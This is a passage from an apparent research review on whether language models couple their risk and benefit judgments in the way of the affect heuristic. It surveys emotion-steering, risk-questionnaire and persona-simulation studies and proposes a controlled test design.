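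| With four rated examples | 10 | 16 |
| With a definition of the quality | 6 | 5 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0 | 4 |

The definition of economic value told models to ignore moral and emotional connotations. That one sentence removed the significant correlation in 14 of the 19 models, so many of them may have misread the question rather than misjudged the price. The original prompt asked them to rate "the sentence" in terms of the object's value, on a scale with negative numbers, and a model could easily take −10 to mean "bad". Models could easily misread a question about how "risky" something is in a similar way if they are given a scale from 1 to 7 with no further explanation.

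Spillover was most general in a few small models. Gemma 3 4B's price ratings correlated with morality at 0.95 when it had the definition and at 0.80 when it reasoned step by step. For Qwen2.5 7B, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.68. Giving GPT-5.4 nano the definition or having it reason step by step reduced the correlation from 0.46 to below 0.2, but adding examples raised it to 0.83.

Step-by-step reasoning succeeded in Cho and colleagues' study, but steering corrupted the reasoning itself in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The likely reason is that the steering was a stronger influence. Lu and colleagues pushed the activations as far as they could while the answers still changed steadily, whereas Cho and colleagues measured whatever influence morality had in ordinary use. Reasoning may correct a weak influence by directing the model to the relevant facts, but fail when the influence is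 strong enough to determine which facts the model writes down.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept price separate from morality, which is encouraging, but grammar and price are easy cases because they have answers that a model can know. Chae and colleagues tested ten judges, including the newer Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all ten gave higher average scores to selections labelled as their own. The judges were rating the originality of sets of story ingredients, which has no factual answer that could have countered the label's influence.

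Questions about risk and benefit differ in how much the facts constrain the answer. Deaths per unit of electricity are like a retail price, and a capable model will probably report them accurately whatever its evaluation of nuclear power. A rating of how risky nuclear power is "to society" is more like a rating of originality, which the facts constrain less, and they constrain it even less when the technology has no accident record.

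## What happens to risk estimates when emotion is induced

To show that affect causes a change in a risk estimate, researchers have to change the affect and leave the facts alone. Suppose the analyst gives a model a distressing story about a house fire before she asks about nuclear power. In terms of the earlier equations, the story may change affect by some amount Δ*a*, but it has no bearing on the true risk *r* or the true benefit *b*. Then

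change in *R* = −*λ*Δ*a*

change in *B* = *μ*Δ*a*

Because the story is unpleasant, Δ*a* is negative, so a model that uses the affect heuristic should give a higher risk rating and a lower benefit rating. Affect contributes −*λμ* var(*a*) to the covariance between the two ratings, which is zero if affect doesn't change the benefit rating (*μ* = 0). An experiment that measures only risk can therefore show that emotion changes risk estimates, but it can't show risk-benefit coupling.

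Researchers have induced emotion in models mainly through emotional prompts and activation steering. Emotional prompts, such as a story, a picture or an instruction to feel afraid, work with any model, but the model may treat the material as information about the question or as a hint about the answer the user wants. Activation steering gives the model no extra text to interpret, but it requires access to the model's internals, and strong steering can also disrupt much of the model's other behavior.

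### A fear direction in a model that inspects buildings

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) tested steering on an engineering task, grading the safety of buildings after an earthquake. The model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, first writes a structured report on photographs of a building, noting hazards such as leaning walls. The software then retrieves similar cases and inspection rules, and the model grades the building green (inspected), yellow (restricted use) or red (unsafe). Of the 65 buildings in the test set, 37 were unsafe.

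Without steering, the model graded only ten of the 37 unsafe buildings red (27.0 per cent), and it graded no safe buildings red.

Zhou took the fear direction from photographs of unrelated scenes that people had labelled with emotions. Zhou filtered out pictures of rubble, disasters, construction sites and war so that the direction would not simply represent damage. The direction was the average activation for 211 frightening scenes minus the average for 211 neutral ones, calculated at each of three late layers. Adding half of this direction while the model assessed the buildings raised detection of unsafe buildings to 75.7 per cent (28 of 37). But the model now also graded ten of the 28 buildings that were not unsafe red.

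Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell hazards from non-hazards from its decision criterion, the amount of evidence it requires before it declares a hazard. Let *H* be the share of unsafe buildings that the model grades red, and *F* the share of other buildings that it grades red. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A higher *d′* means better discrimination. A positive *c* means the judge needs a lot of evidence to grade a building red, and a negative *c* means it needs little. Zhou adjusted the proportions slightly because *z* is infinite at 0 and 1.

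| Condition | Unsafe buildings graded red (of 37) | Other buildings graded red (of 28) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.521 | 1.354 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.028 | −0.161 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.107 | 2.168 |
| Random direction added | 12 | 2 | 0.922 | 0.904 |

Adding the fear direction lowered the criterion by 1.515 and *d′* by 0.493. The model found more unsafe buildings because it became more likely to grade any building red, not because it got better at recognising damage. A random direction of the same size raised detection by only 5.4 percentage points and a happiness direction by 2.7 points, and neither change was statistically significant.

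The change in the criterion is more certain than the fall in discrimination. If the unsteered model had wrongly graded a single building red, its *d′* would have been about 1.03, the same as with fear added, but its criterion would still have been above 1. The random direction also lowered the criterion by 0.450, nearly a third as much as fear did, so some of the effect may come from any disturbance to the network. Zhou tried only one random direction at this strength. Five others at twice the strength raised detection by at most 10.8 points, compared with 62.2 points for the fear direction.

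Signal detection analysis can't show whether fear made the buildings seem more dangerous to the model. Adding the same amount to the perceived danger of every building would produce the same grades as lowering the threshold by that amount. Only the increase in perceived danger would be a change in a risk estimate, which is what the affect heuristic predicts.

Zhou steered the report-writing and grading stages separately. Steering only the writing produced 94.4 per cent of the increase in detection, while steering only the grading, with the report held fixed, produced 5.6 per cent, which was not significant. Fear therefore acted on how the model described the evidence rather than on how it graded a given description.

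The steering evidently altered the reports in ways that the severity scores don't capture. The total severity of the hazards in the reports rose by an average of 1.55 when Zhou added the fear direction and by 1.29 when Zhou subtracted it, even though the grades moved in opposite directions. Across buildings, changes in reported severity and grade correlated at only 0.31.

It is also unclear whether the result reflects a specific effect of fear or a general effect of negative valence. The obvious comparison is with sadness, which is unpleasant but less closely related to threat. Zhou could not use the sadness direction because every positive strength made the model label nearly all the test scenes as sad. A general effect would be closer to the affect heuristic, but the system included no question about benefits, such as the value of keeping a building open.

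### Investment choices after irrelevant pictures

Zheng (2026) tested eight OpenAI models in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* and found that emotional material can change a model's choices while barely changing its estimates. In each trial, a model saw a picture and described the memories it brought to mind. The model was told that the picture was unrelated to the investment task. It then chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. The stock paid $10 three times in four if it was good and once in four if it was bad. After choosing, the model saw the stock's latest result and estimated the probability that the stock was good.

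The stock stayed the same for the six trials of each conversation, so this probability had an exact answer. After *k* wins in *n* trials, it is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 3^(*n* − 2*k*))

One win in one trial makes it 75 per cent, and two wins in two trials make it 90 per cent.

Volunteers had rated the pictures from −2 (most negative) to +2 (most positive), and Zheng divided them into ten groups by rating. Each step towards more positive pictures raised the probability of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. The models chose the stock less than 40 per cent of the time after the most negative pictures and about 52 per cent of the time after the most positive. Their estimates of the probability that the stock was good rose by only 0.03 points per step, which is indistinguishable from zero.

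This gap counts against the idea that affect drives models' estimates. In the affect heuristic, a good feeling makes something seem less risky, and the choice follows from that belief. In this experiment, the models' choices changed, but their probability estimates were nearly the same after a cheerful picture as after a grim one. A change in a model's choices after emotional material therefore does not by itself show that its risk estimates changed.

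The order of the questions explains part of the gap, because the models gave their estimates last, after making a choice and seeing a new result. When Zheng asked for the estimate straight after the picture, it rose by 0.38 points per step, or 3.8 points over ten steps. This effect was clearly significant, but much smaller than the pictures' effect on choices in the main experiment.

The models' choices also matched their beliefs poorly for reasons unrelated to emotion. The stock's expected payoff is 10*P* − 5 dollars, so it beats the $3 bond only if *P* is above 80 per cent. The models bought the stock much more often than their own estimates justified, even when Zheng removed the pictures.

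The pictures seem to have affected choices through the recollections they prompted. When the same picture led to a more cheerful recollection, the model was more likely to buy the stock. Once Zheng controlled for the recollection's sentiment, the picture's own rating no longer significantly predicted the choice. The recollection stayed in the conversation, so the model may simply have continued in the same tone. Some recollections also mentioned investing, as when a picture of a happy man with a pile of money led one model to write about how well Apple's shares had done. Pictures of financial markets had the largest effect, but pictures of sport and weather also changed choices, and those effects are harder to attribute to financial information.

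A more lasting change of tone, made through training, did affect the estimates. Zheng fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o mini on invented positive restaurant reviews and another on invented negative ones. The copy trained on positive reviews bought the stock 51 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the other, and gave higher probabilities that the stock was good. Training on invented financial news instead produced a larger gap in purchases, 59 per cent compared with 34. Restaurant reviews contain no information about the stock, so the result with reviews is some evidence that a model's general outlook can affect its beliefs.

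Even a large shift in belief would not have shown coupling here, because a single probability, *P*, determines both the stock's risk and its benefit. The chance of losing money is 0.75 − 0.5*P*, and the expected payoff is 10*P* − 5. A 3.8-point rise in *P* lowers the chance of a loss by 1.9 points and raises the expected payoff by 38 cents. An unbiased judge who became more optimistic about the stock would also lower the risk estimate and raise the benefit estimate.

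### Fear and anger in gambles

Fear and anger are both negative emotions, but psychologists generally find that frightened people avoid risks and angry people accept them. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models show the same difference. They compared two ways of inducing an emotion in a model: prompting it to act as a person feeling that emotion, and steering it along a direction for that emotion.

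The main model was Qwen3 4B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It chose between a certain sum and a gamble, such as $50 for certain or a 60 per cent chance of $90. The gamble is worth $54 on average, so a model that maximises its expected winnings should take it. When no emotion was induced, Qwen3 4B nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value.

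A prompt describing fear made the model refuse almost every gamble, however good, and describing the fear as mild did not reliably weaken the effect. A prompt describing anger made it gamble even when the certain sum was worth more. Steering shifted its choices in the same directions but by less, and the model still gambled more often as the gamble improved.

If fear and anger also affected risk ratings differently, the affect heuristic would not fully explain the result. For example, a frightening story and an equally unpleasant story that provokes anger might change a model's risk rating of nuclear power in opposite directions. A model that relied only on an overall sense of good or bad should respond to both stories in the same way.

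The models' written reasoning suggests that prompting and steering work differently. In Tak and colleagues' examples from a larger version, Qwen3 8B, the prompted model wrote that the user wanted it to pretend to be frightened, then worked out what a frightened person would choose. That is a prediction about people, much like the answers models give when assigned a persona. Psychology texts often describe how fear and anger affect gambling, so a model could reproduce the human pattern without changing its own evaluation of the gamble.

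Steering avoided the role-play but could confuse the model. The unsteered Qwen3 8B was indifferent between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. When steered strongly towards fear, it wrote that it was shaking, repeated the question many times and misread it as asking which option was worse. It eventually chose the $100 today, as a frightened person might well do, but the choice may have come from the misreading. Strong steering also made Qwen3 4B's choices less responsive to the gambles' expected value.

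An emotion direction may not represent exactly the emotion it is named after. Steering Qwen3 4B towards either anger or sadness made it more generous when it was asked how much public help to give people in financial hardship, whereas angry people tend to become less generous. Tak and colleagues suggest that their anger direction may also include moral outrage, which would favour helping the victims of misfortune.

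The researchers also estimated how much weight the model's choices gave to each probability. After a prompt describing fear, even a high chance of winning received little weight. This resembles a pessimistic estimate of risk, but the prompt stated every probability exactly, and the researchers inferred the weights from choices without asking the model how risky the gamble was or how attractive the prize was. The investment experiment showed a gap between beliefs and choices, so after the fear prompt the model might have reported the correct probability and still refused to gamble.

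### Steering ratings of everyday risks

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) came closer to the analyst's question in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*. They had Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, rate how risky 150 activities are, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely risky). The activities included bungee jumping, betting on horses and cheating in an exam.

The vectors the researchers added encode a preference for risk, not an emotion. To build their main vector, they had the model choose repeatedly between two gambles, each with a mix of chances to win $0, $50 or $100. The chosen gamble stayed, and a new random one replaced the other. After 3,000 choices, the gambles the model had kept most often showed which mixes it preferred. The researchers then asked the model how much each gamble appealed to it, recorded its activations and used regression to find the combination of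 activations that best predicted its preferences.

Adding or subtracting this vector significantly changed the risk ratings. It also changed how the model completed sentences about the activities. Steering towards risk-seeking produced milder phrases such as "slightly risky" and "a minor offense", while steering away from it produced stronger disapproval, such as "never right". Gemma's risk ratings can therefore change even when the facts about the activities stay the same.

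What the vector represents is less clear. A model that simply preferred more money would keep the gambles most likely to pay $100, so a vector fitted to its choices could partly encode how good something is. Lower risk ratings would then look like the affect heuristic, because making an activity seem more attractive would also make it seem safer. If the vector encodes only a tolerance for danger, the change in ratings is unrelated to liking the activities.

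The layers at which steering worked best add to the uncertainty. When Zhu and colleagues steered the model, ratings changed most at layer 8 and choices between gambles changed most at layer 39. They compare this to people, who perceive a situation before they decide what to do. But they also built a second vector for the same preference, based on how much the model would pay to play each gamble. The two vectors had a correlation of 0.64 at layer 41 but only 0.04 at layer 10, so they were almost unrelated near the layer where steering changed ratings most. The researchers compared their main vector with this one and with a contrast between risk words and safety words, but not with random directions, which would have shown how much any large disturbance changes the ratings.

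The study did not collect benefit ratings, but some of the sentence completions mention benefits. When pushed towards risk-seeking along the main vector, Gemma described riding a motorcycle as "a very exhilarating experience". When pushed the other way, it said riding was "not for everyone". We would expect this pattern if the model judged riskier activities to be less beneficial. With the second vector, however, the push away from risk produced the more enthusiastic answer ("absolutely amazing"), and the push towards it produced "rewarding but risky". The completions are too few to show whether the model links risk and benefit in this way, and the results from the two vectors conflict.

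### Why the benefit rating is needed

None of these four experiments asked a model to rate both the risk and the benefit of the same items. With both ratings, an analyst can separate affect from the intervention's other effects. Suppose a model normally rates nuclear power 6 for risk and 2 for benefit on a seven-point scale, and the analyst steers it along a direction meant to make its evaluation more favourable.

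| What the steering does | Risk rating of 6 | Benefit rating of 2 | If she reverses the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves the evaluation | falls | rises | both changes reverse |
| Reduces concern about danger only | falls | stays the same | the change in risk reverses |
| Makes high numbers more likely | rises | rises | both changes reverse |
| Disrupts the model | falls towards 4 | rises towards 4 | both ratings still move towards 4 |

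Disruption is the most misleading possibility, because a confused model may give answers closer to the middle of the scale. This would lower a high risk rating and raise a low benefit rating, as the affect heuristic predicts. Steering in both directions would expose the problem. In Zhou's experiment, adding and subtracting fear had opposite effects on the grades, which counts against disruption. But both raised the severity scores, which disruption could explain.

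The analyst should also include a technology that the model considers safe and useful, such as vaccination. If steering only pushes ratings towards the middle, the model will rate vaccination as riskier and less beneficial, and nuclear power as safer and more beneficial. If steering makes the model's evaluations more positive in general, it will rate both technologies as safer and more beneficial. She would also have to check that steering had not mainly changed the model's tendency to agree with statements, which shares an internal direction with valence in some models.

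Most of the emotion in these experiments was incidental, meaning it came from scenes, pictures or instructions unrelated to the thing judged. The effect of incidental emotion on people is also uncertain. Zhou cites a meta-analysis that linked fear to higher risk estimates and less risk-taking, but also a recent large experiment in which incidental emotion did not significantly change people's risk preferences. If a sad story adds half a point to every risk rating and subtracts half a point from every benefit rating, the correlation between risk and benefit across technologies stays the same. Such a result would show that affect can move the two ratings in opposite directions, but it would not explain why a model rates nuclear power as riskier and less useful than vaccination.

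The range of models tested is also narrow. Researchers outside the companies can steer only models whose internals they can access, and the steering results above come mostly from models with fewer than ten billion parameters. The investment experiment needed no such access, and its pictures influenced the GPT-5.4 models less than they influenced the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

An experiment on integral affect would attach the valence to the technology itself. Researchers could use the method Berg and Kaiser applied to meaningless place names to pair the name of an invented technology with good or bad valence, keeping the accident record and output the same for both versions. They could then ask the model how risky the technology is in one conversation and how useful it is in another, with the hidden trace of the steering included in both. If the model rated the version with bad valence as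 both riskier and less useful, the difference could not come from the model's information about the technology.

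## Asking models for risk and benefit together

No published study appears to have asked language models to rate both the risk and the benefit of the same items, or to have used a model to repeat Finucane and colleagues' experiment with one-sided texts. The closest research measures how risky a model rates something, how willing the model is to do it, or occasionally both. Some of these studies would have been direct tests if they had asked one more question.

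### What the risk questionnaires leave out

Several of these studies use DOSPERT (the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale), a questionnaire that psychologists developed for people. The 2006 version lists 30 activities from five areas of life, such as betting a day's income at the horse races or disagreeing with an authority figure. Respondents say how likely they would be to do each one, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

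In an earlier version of the DOSPERT scale, respondents rated how likely they were to engage in each activity, then its risks and its expected benefits, according to *DOSPERT Scale*, a page on the psychologist Elke Weber's website. *Domain-Specific Risk Taking* (Weber, 2003) used a scale from 1 (no benefits at all) to 5 (great benefits) to measure "the benefits you would obtain from each situation". No study of language models appears to have used these benefit questions.

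An early study, *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (2024), gave several models the DOSPERT questionnaire five times each. A model's scores varied little between runs but differed consistently from other models' scores. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and excluded 25 that were too erratic or not capable enough. Among the other 29, average DOSPERT scores predicted how risky a model's advice was when people described real dilemmas, such as whether to start a new career. A model that scored one point higher on the seven-point scale recommended the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often. Models' choices between gambles and guaranteed sums did not predict their advice.

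A model's answers to a questionnaire can therefore tell us something about the advice it gives. But willingness to do something is not the same as perceived risk. Suppose a model's willingness *T* rises with the benefit it sees and falls with the risk:

*T* = *gB* − *hR*

where *g* and *h* are the weights it gives to each. If both weights are 1, a model that rates skydiving 6 for risk and 5 for benefit is exactly as willing to try it as one that rates it 3 for risk and 2 for benefit. Knowing *T* tells us nothing about whether *R* and *B* depend on each other.

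When asked about a skydiving class, Grok 4.20 chose 6 and described skydiving as exhilarating, while GPT 5.6 Terra chose 3 and cited "the significant physical risk involved". One explanation mentions only a benefit and the other only a risk, as we might expect if each model relied on an overall impression. But a model that weighed both might also mention only the side that supports its answer. Fish and colleagues did not ask either model to rate the risk and the benefit separately.

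Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, came closest to a direct test. They asked Qwen2.5 7B, in separate prompts, how likely it was to engage in each DOSPERT activity and how risky the activity was. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. They also tested three copies of the model that they had trained on choices between gambles, each with a different attitude to risk.

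With a third prompt about benefits, the researchers could have measured the correlation between risk and benefit ratings. They could also have tested whether a copy trained to accept riskier gambles rated the same activities as safer, more beneficial or both. But they would have needed to analyse the 30 activities individually instead of averaging the ratings within the five areas of life, as they did.

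DOSPERT would be an imperfect test even with its benefit questions restored. It asks what benefits "you" would obtain, and a model obtains none from sunbathing. Nobody has reliable figures for the risk and benefit of revealing a friend's secret. Several activities are also morally wrong, such as passing off someone else's work as one's own, and moral disapproval affects unrelated ratings in some models.

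A model's answers about risk can also change without any change in its behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured the effects on two questionnaires, one of them DOSPERT, and on two games in which a player can keep pursuing a reward at the risk of losing it. Steering directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people or personality traits shifted questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but never changed how the models played. When the directions were built from the model's own moves in the games, they changed its play in all 16 tests and had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires.

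An analyst who lowers a model's risk rating by steering it therefore can't assume that the model would also act as if the danger were lower. But she could copy this experiment's controls. Kocielnik and colleagues steered each model along eight random directions and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of those directions.

### Whether a risk estimate is a belief or a preference

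*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) separates beliefs about risk from the decisions based on them. Six models and 100 people navigated a simulated drone, assessed the urgency of medical cases and allocated investments. In each task they reported how risky the situation was, then chose an action on a five-step scale from cautious to aggressive. For each participant, Sun and colleagues fitted a curve relating perceived risk to the chosen action. The curve's average height measures how boldly the participant acts across all levels of perceived risk.

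Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two.

The affect heuristic describes how the belief forms, but Sun and colleagues studied what happens afterward. Their boldness score may partly reflect perceived benefit, which they did not measure. A model that expects a large return from an investment will choose more aggressively than one that sees the same risk but expects a smaller return.

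Coupling between risk and benefit judgments may depend on the kind of question. In February 2026, Bini, Cong and colleagues reported that larger and newer models were more rational on questions about beliefs but more like people on questions about preferences. Instructing models to make rational decisions reduced their biases. The models tested are all at least ten months old, so the results do not cover the current generation.

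A belief question, unlike a preference question, has a correct answer, at least in principle. The probability that a fair coin will land heads after three tails is a belief question, and whether to take $50 now or $60 next year is a preference question. An estimate of how many people a power source will kill is therefore a belief. A rating of how "risky" it is, from 1 to 7, is partly a preference, because the rater has to decide how many deaths deserve a 7 and whether one disaster is worse than many small accidents. A benefit rating usually involves even more preference, because the rater has to weigh benefits such as cheap electricity and clean air against each other.

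If the same pattern holds for the affect heuristic, newer models should judge risk and benefit separately when they estimate quantities but may link them, as people do, when they give ratings. This is an extrapolation from other biases, but Fish and colleagues found a similar split with gambles. When the prize was $10, models often treated the choice as a maths problem and picked the option with the higher expected value. Their attitudes to risk affected their choices only when the prizes reached about $1,000. Asking only for death rates might likewise measure recall and arithmetic, so a full test needs to include both estimates and ratings.

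Large benchmarks of cognitive bias do not appear to fill the gap. *CogBias* (2026) presents three heuristics as fundamental, all of which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in the 1970s: representativeness (judging probability by how closely something resembles a category), availability (judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind), and anchoring (adjusting too little from an initial number). The affect heuristic came later and is not one of the three.

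*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test of risk compensation, the tendency to behave more riskily when a rule has made an activity safer. The prompt describes a risky option and asks how likely the model would be to go ahead with it. A second version adds that a new regulation has reduced the risk. The test changes the risk and measures willingness, but it doesn't measure perceived benefit. If the final question were about the option's benefit instead, the test would resemble half of Finucane and colleagues' experiment.

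### Models that play survey respondents

Giving one model a thousand personas, such as a retired teacher in Portugal who values tradition, would produce a thousand pairs of risk and benefit ratings for nuclear power. But any correlation across personas would depend on the model's predictions about people, and models seem to predict that people are more consistent than they are.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey, which covered 28 countries. Two models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 15 attitude questions as those people. The researchers then calculated how many independent patterns the answers contained, which they call effective dimensions. Their measure is equivalent to

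effective dimensions = 15 / (1 + 14*m*)

where *m* is the average squared correlation between two different questions. If the questions are unrelated, *m* is 0 and the result is 15. If any answer perfectly predicts all the others, *m* is 1 and so is the result.

| Respondents | Effective dimensions | Typical correlation between two questions (√*m*, ignoring sign) |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 9.67 | 0.20 |
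| GPT-5-mini | 5.31 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.03 | 0.38 |

The models' answers were almost twice as strongly correlated as real people's. This may be partly because the models relied heavily on persona details that sounded relevant to the question. When GPT-5-mini answered a question about personal responsibility for climate change, the persona's concern for nature accounted for 62.4 per cent of the predictable variation, compared with 24.9 per cent in people. In a survey about nuclear power, the same detail could determine both the risk and the benefit rating. Repeating the question would not restore the variety found in people's answers. When GPT-5-mini answered repeatedly as the same persona, its answers varied only 12 per cent as much as people's answers did for reasons the persona did not capture.

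In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that four other models also exaggerated the importance of personal characteristics, and that more capable models were no better. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 per cent of the variation in the models' answers.

An exaggeration of this size could create most of an inverse correlation by itself. If political views explained 67 per cent of the variation in ratings of both the risk and the benefit of nuclear power, pushed the two ratings in opposite directions, and were the only link between them, the correlation would be −0.67. With 1.5 per cent instead of 67, it would be −0.015.

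Simulated respondents are also an unreliable way to test whether affect causes the correlation. Psychologists often use mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third (the indirect effect). In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a workplace questionnaire in the role of real Lithuanian employees. On four of seven paths where the real employees' answers showed no significant indirect effect, the simulated answers showed one. Similarly, a researcher who asked simulated people how they felt about nuclear power could find that feeling linked their risk and benefit ratings, even if it doesn't in real people.

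### A full test

A direct test should question the model itself, without a persona, and should include some technologies that do not exist. The analyst could describe 25 invented power sources by combining five death rates with five levels of electricity output. Every death rate would appear once with every output, so the true correlation between risk and benefit would be exactly zero. She could then estimate how strongly each rating depends on each figure:

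*R* = *p*₁*r* + *q*₁*b*

*B* = *p*₂*b* + *q*₂*r*

If a judge assessed risk and benefit independently, *q*₁ and *q*₂ would both be zero. In the earlier example of fair affect, both were −0.2.

Invented names also stop a model from answering from memory. Efendic and colleagues put their materials and data online, so a model may have learned both the texts and the result psychologists expect. Each description should give both figures, because a missing figure could itself make the item seem dangerous. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B strongly preferred a gamble with known 50–50 odds to one with unknown odds, even though the prompt gave it no reason to.

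The test also needs real technologies and treatments, because a model may show attitudes toward nuclear power that it would not show toward an unfamiliar name. Medicines would work well because a clinical trial can report both how many patients recovered and how many had serious side effects. The analyst could describe each item with the same figures under its real name and under an invented one. The 71 statements about AI from Brauner and colleagues would allow a comparison with people, but nobody knows the true risks and benefits of what they describe.

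The main test should use separate elicitation, with joint elicitation as a comparison.

For the real items, the analyst would add texts that present either the risk or the benefit as high or low and give a fixed figure for the other. The analyst would compare these with a neutral text of the same length, perhaps about the history of the technology's name. Finucane and colleagues' students rated everything before and after reading, so their first ratings may have influenced their second. A model can be given the neutral text in a fresh conversation that contains no earlier ratings. Testing both attributes matters because Efendic and colleagues found that the texts changed people's risk judgements more than their benefit judgements.

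These changes in information can reveal coupling, but to test whether affect causes it, the analyst also needs to change affect alone. She could describe a fictional process and say that engineers discovered it while studying roses, or while clearing a blocked sewer. Neither origin affects the stated death rate or output. She should test moral details separately, such as whether the inventor gave money to a hospital or stole from one, because spillover in most of the models Cho and colleagues tested came from morality rather than pleasantness. In separate conversations, she would ask how favourably the model rates the process, to check that the detail had changed its evaluation.

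The researcher should define risk and benefit in one set of questions and leave them undefined in another. Half the scales should run in reverse, so that a tendency to choose high numbers cancels out. She should also ask for estimates that the figures don't fully determine, such as how many deaths to expect over the next ten years given the number in the past ten. A question about something that affect should not influence, such as how much land the plant occupies, would show whether a detail was shifting every answer.

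Randomness is easier to deal with. With an open model, the analyst can read the probabilities of the answers 1 to 7, as Zhu and colleagues did, and calculate the average rating without sampling. With a closed model, she would have to repeat each question, and the number of repetitions needed would vary by model. When Sun and colleagues presented the same drone situation repeatedly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the same level of risk every time, while Qwen3-Max's reports had a standard deviation of about half their mean.

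Testing 25 sources, each with a pleasant, an unpleasant and a neutral origin, would take 7,500 short answers per model if each version received two ratings and was repeated 50 times. If repeated ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average difference between pleasant and unpleasant origins would have a standard error from sampling of only about 0.03 points. The choice of stories would add more uncertainty than sampling. A model may react to sewers for a reason specific to sewers, and repeating the same sewer story would not reveal this, so the test needs many different stories.

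She should also test several families of models. Fish and colleagues found that models from the same company tended to have similar scores, so ten models from one company provide much less evidence than ten from different companies. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would help show where any coupling comes from, and comparing older models with newer ones would show whether it weakens or strengthens as models improve.

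Post-training could also produce a pattern that looks like the affect heuristic. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more averse to risk. A uniform rise in risk ratings would not affect their correlation with benefit ratings. But a model trained to be careful about a particular subject, such as weapons, might stress its dangers and avoid praising its uses.

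The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Risk rating after good news about the benefit, with the risk figure fixed | Ratings after an unpleasant but irrelevant detail | Ratings of the 25 invented sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judgements | no change | no change | uncorrelated |
| Inferring low risk from high benefit | no change, but falls if the risk figure is missing | no change | uncorrelated |
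| Reading "risky" as "bad on balance" | falls, but not if the question defines risk | no change | inversely correlated, but not if the question defines the terms |
| Repeating opinions about familiar technologies | no change | no change | uncorrelated, unlike errors for real items |
| Caution from post-training | no change | risk may rise, benefit stays the same | uncorrelated |
| Affect heuristic | falls | risk rises, benefit falls | inversely correlated |

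The irrelevant detail is the most informative part of the test because only the affect heuristic predicts that it will move the risk and benefit ratings in opposite directions. If the detail changed neither the ratings nor the model's stated view of the process, it would have failed to change affect, and the result would be little evidence for or against the heuristic.

A model may also fit more than one row. It might repeat common opinions about nuclear power, treat "risky" as "bad on balance" when the question doesn't define it, and still rate an invented power source accurately when the question defines its terms. Its risk and benefit ratings for real technologies would then be coupled, but not because of affect.

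## Consequences for risk assessment and policy analysis

Linked errors in a model's risk and benefit estimates do the most damage when an analyst subtracts one estimate from the other. Suppose a power project has benefits worth $100 million and expected harm worth $80 million, for a net gain of $20 million. If an unfavourable impression of the project makes the model overestimate the harm by 15 per cent, to $92 million, the project still shows a net gain of $8 million. If the same impression also makes the model underestimate the benefit by 15 per cent, to $85 million, the project shows a net loss of $7 million and the recommendation is reversed, even though neither estimate looks unreasonable on its own.

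A favourable impression can make a bad project look worthwhile in the same way. If the benefits are $100 million and the harm is $120 million, underestimating the harm by 15 per cent still gives an estimated net loss of $2 million. Overestimating the benefits by 15 per cent as well gives an estimated net gain of $13 million.

Coupling matters even if the errors are as likely to be too high as too low. If *B* is the estimate of benefit and *H* the estimate of harm, then

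var(*B* − *H*) = var(*B*) + var(*H*) − 2 cov(*B*, *H*)

Suppose the error in each estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10 million. If the errors are independent, the variance of the net value is 100 + 100, and its standard deviation is $14.1 million. If they correlate at −0.5, their covariance is −50, so the variance is 300 and the standard deviation is $17.3 million. For the project with a true net gain of $20 million, this raises the chance that the analysis shows a loss from about 8 per cent to about 12 per cent.

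No published study appears to have measured whether a model's cost-benefit analysis errs in opposite directions on harm and benefit. Research on models as risk assessors mostly compares their risk estimates with people's or tests their willingness to take risks. An analyst can use this research to judge how far off a model's estimate of harm might be, but not whether its estimate of benefit is also off.

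### Models in place of expert panels

When nobody can measure a risk directly, analysts often use the Delphi method. Experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The process usually takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with language models, each playing five specialists with different backgrounds.

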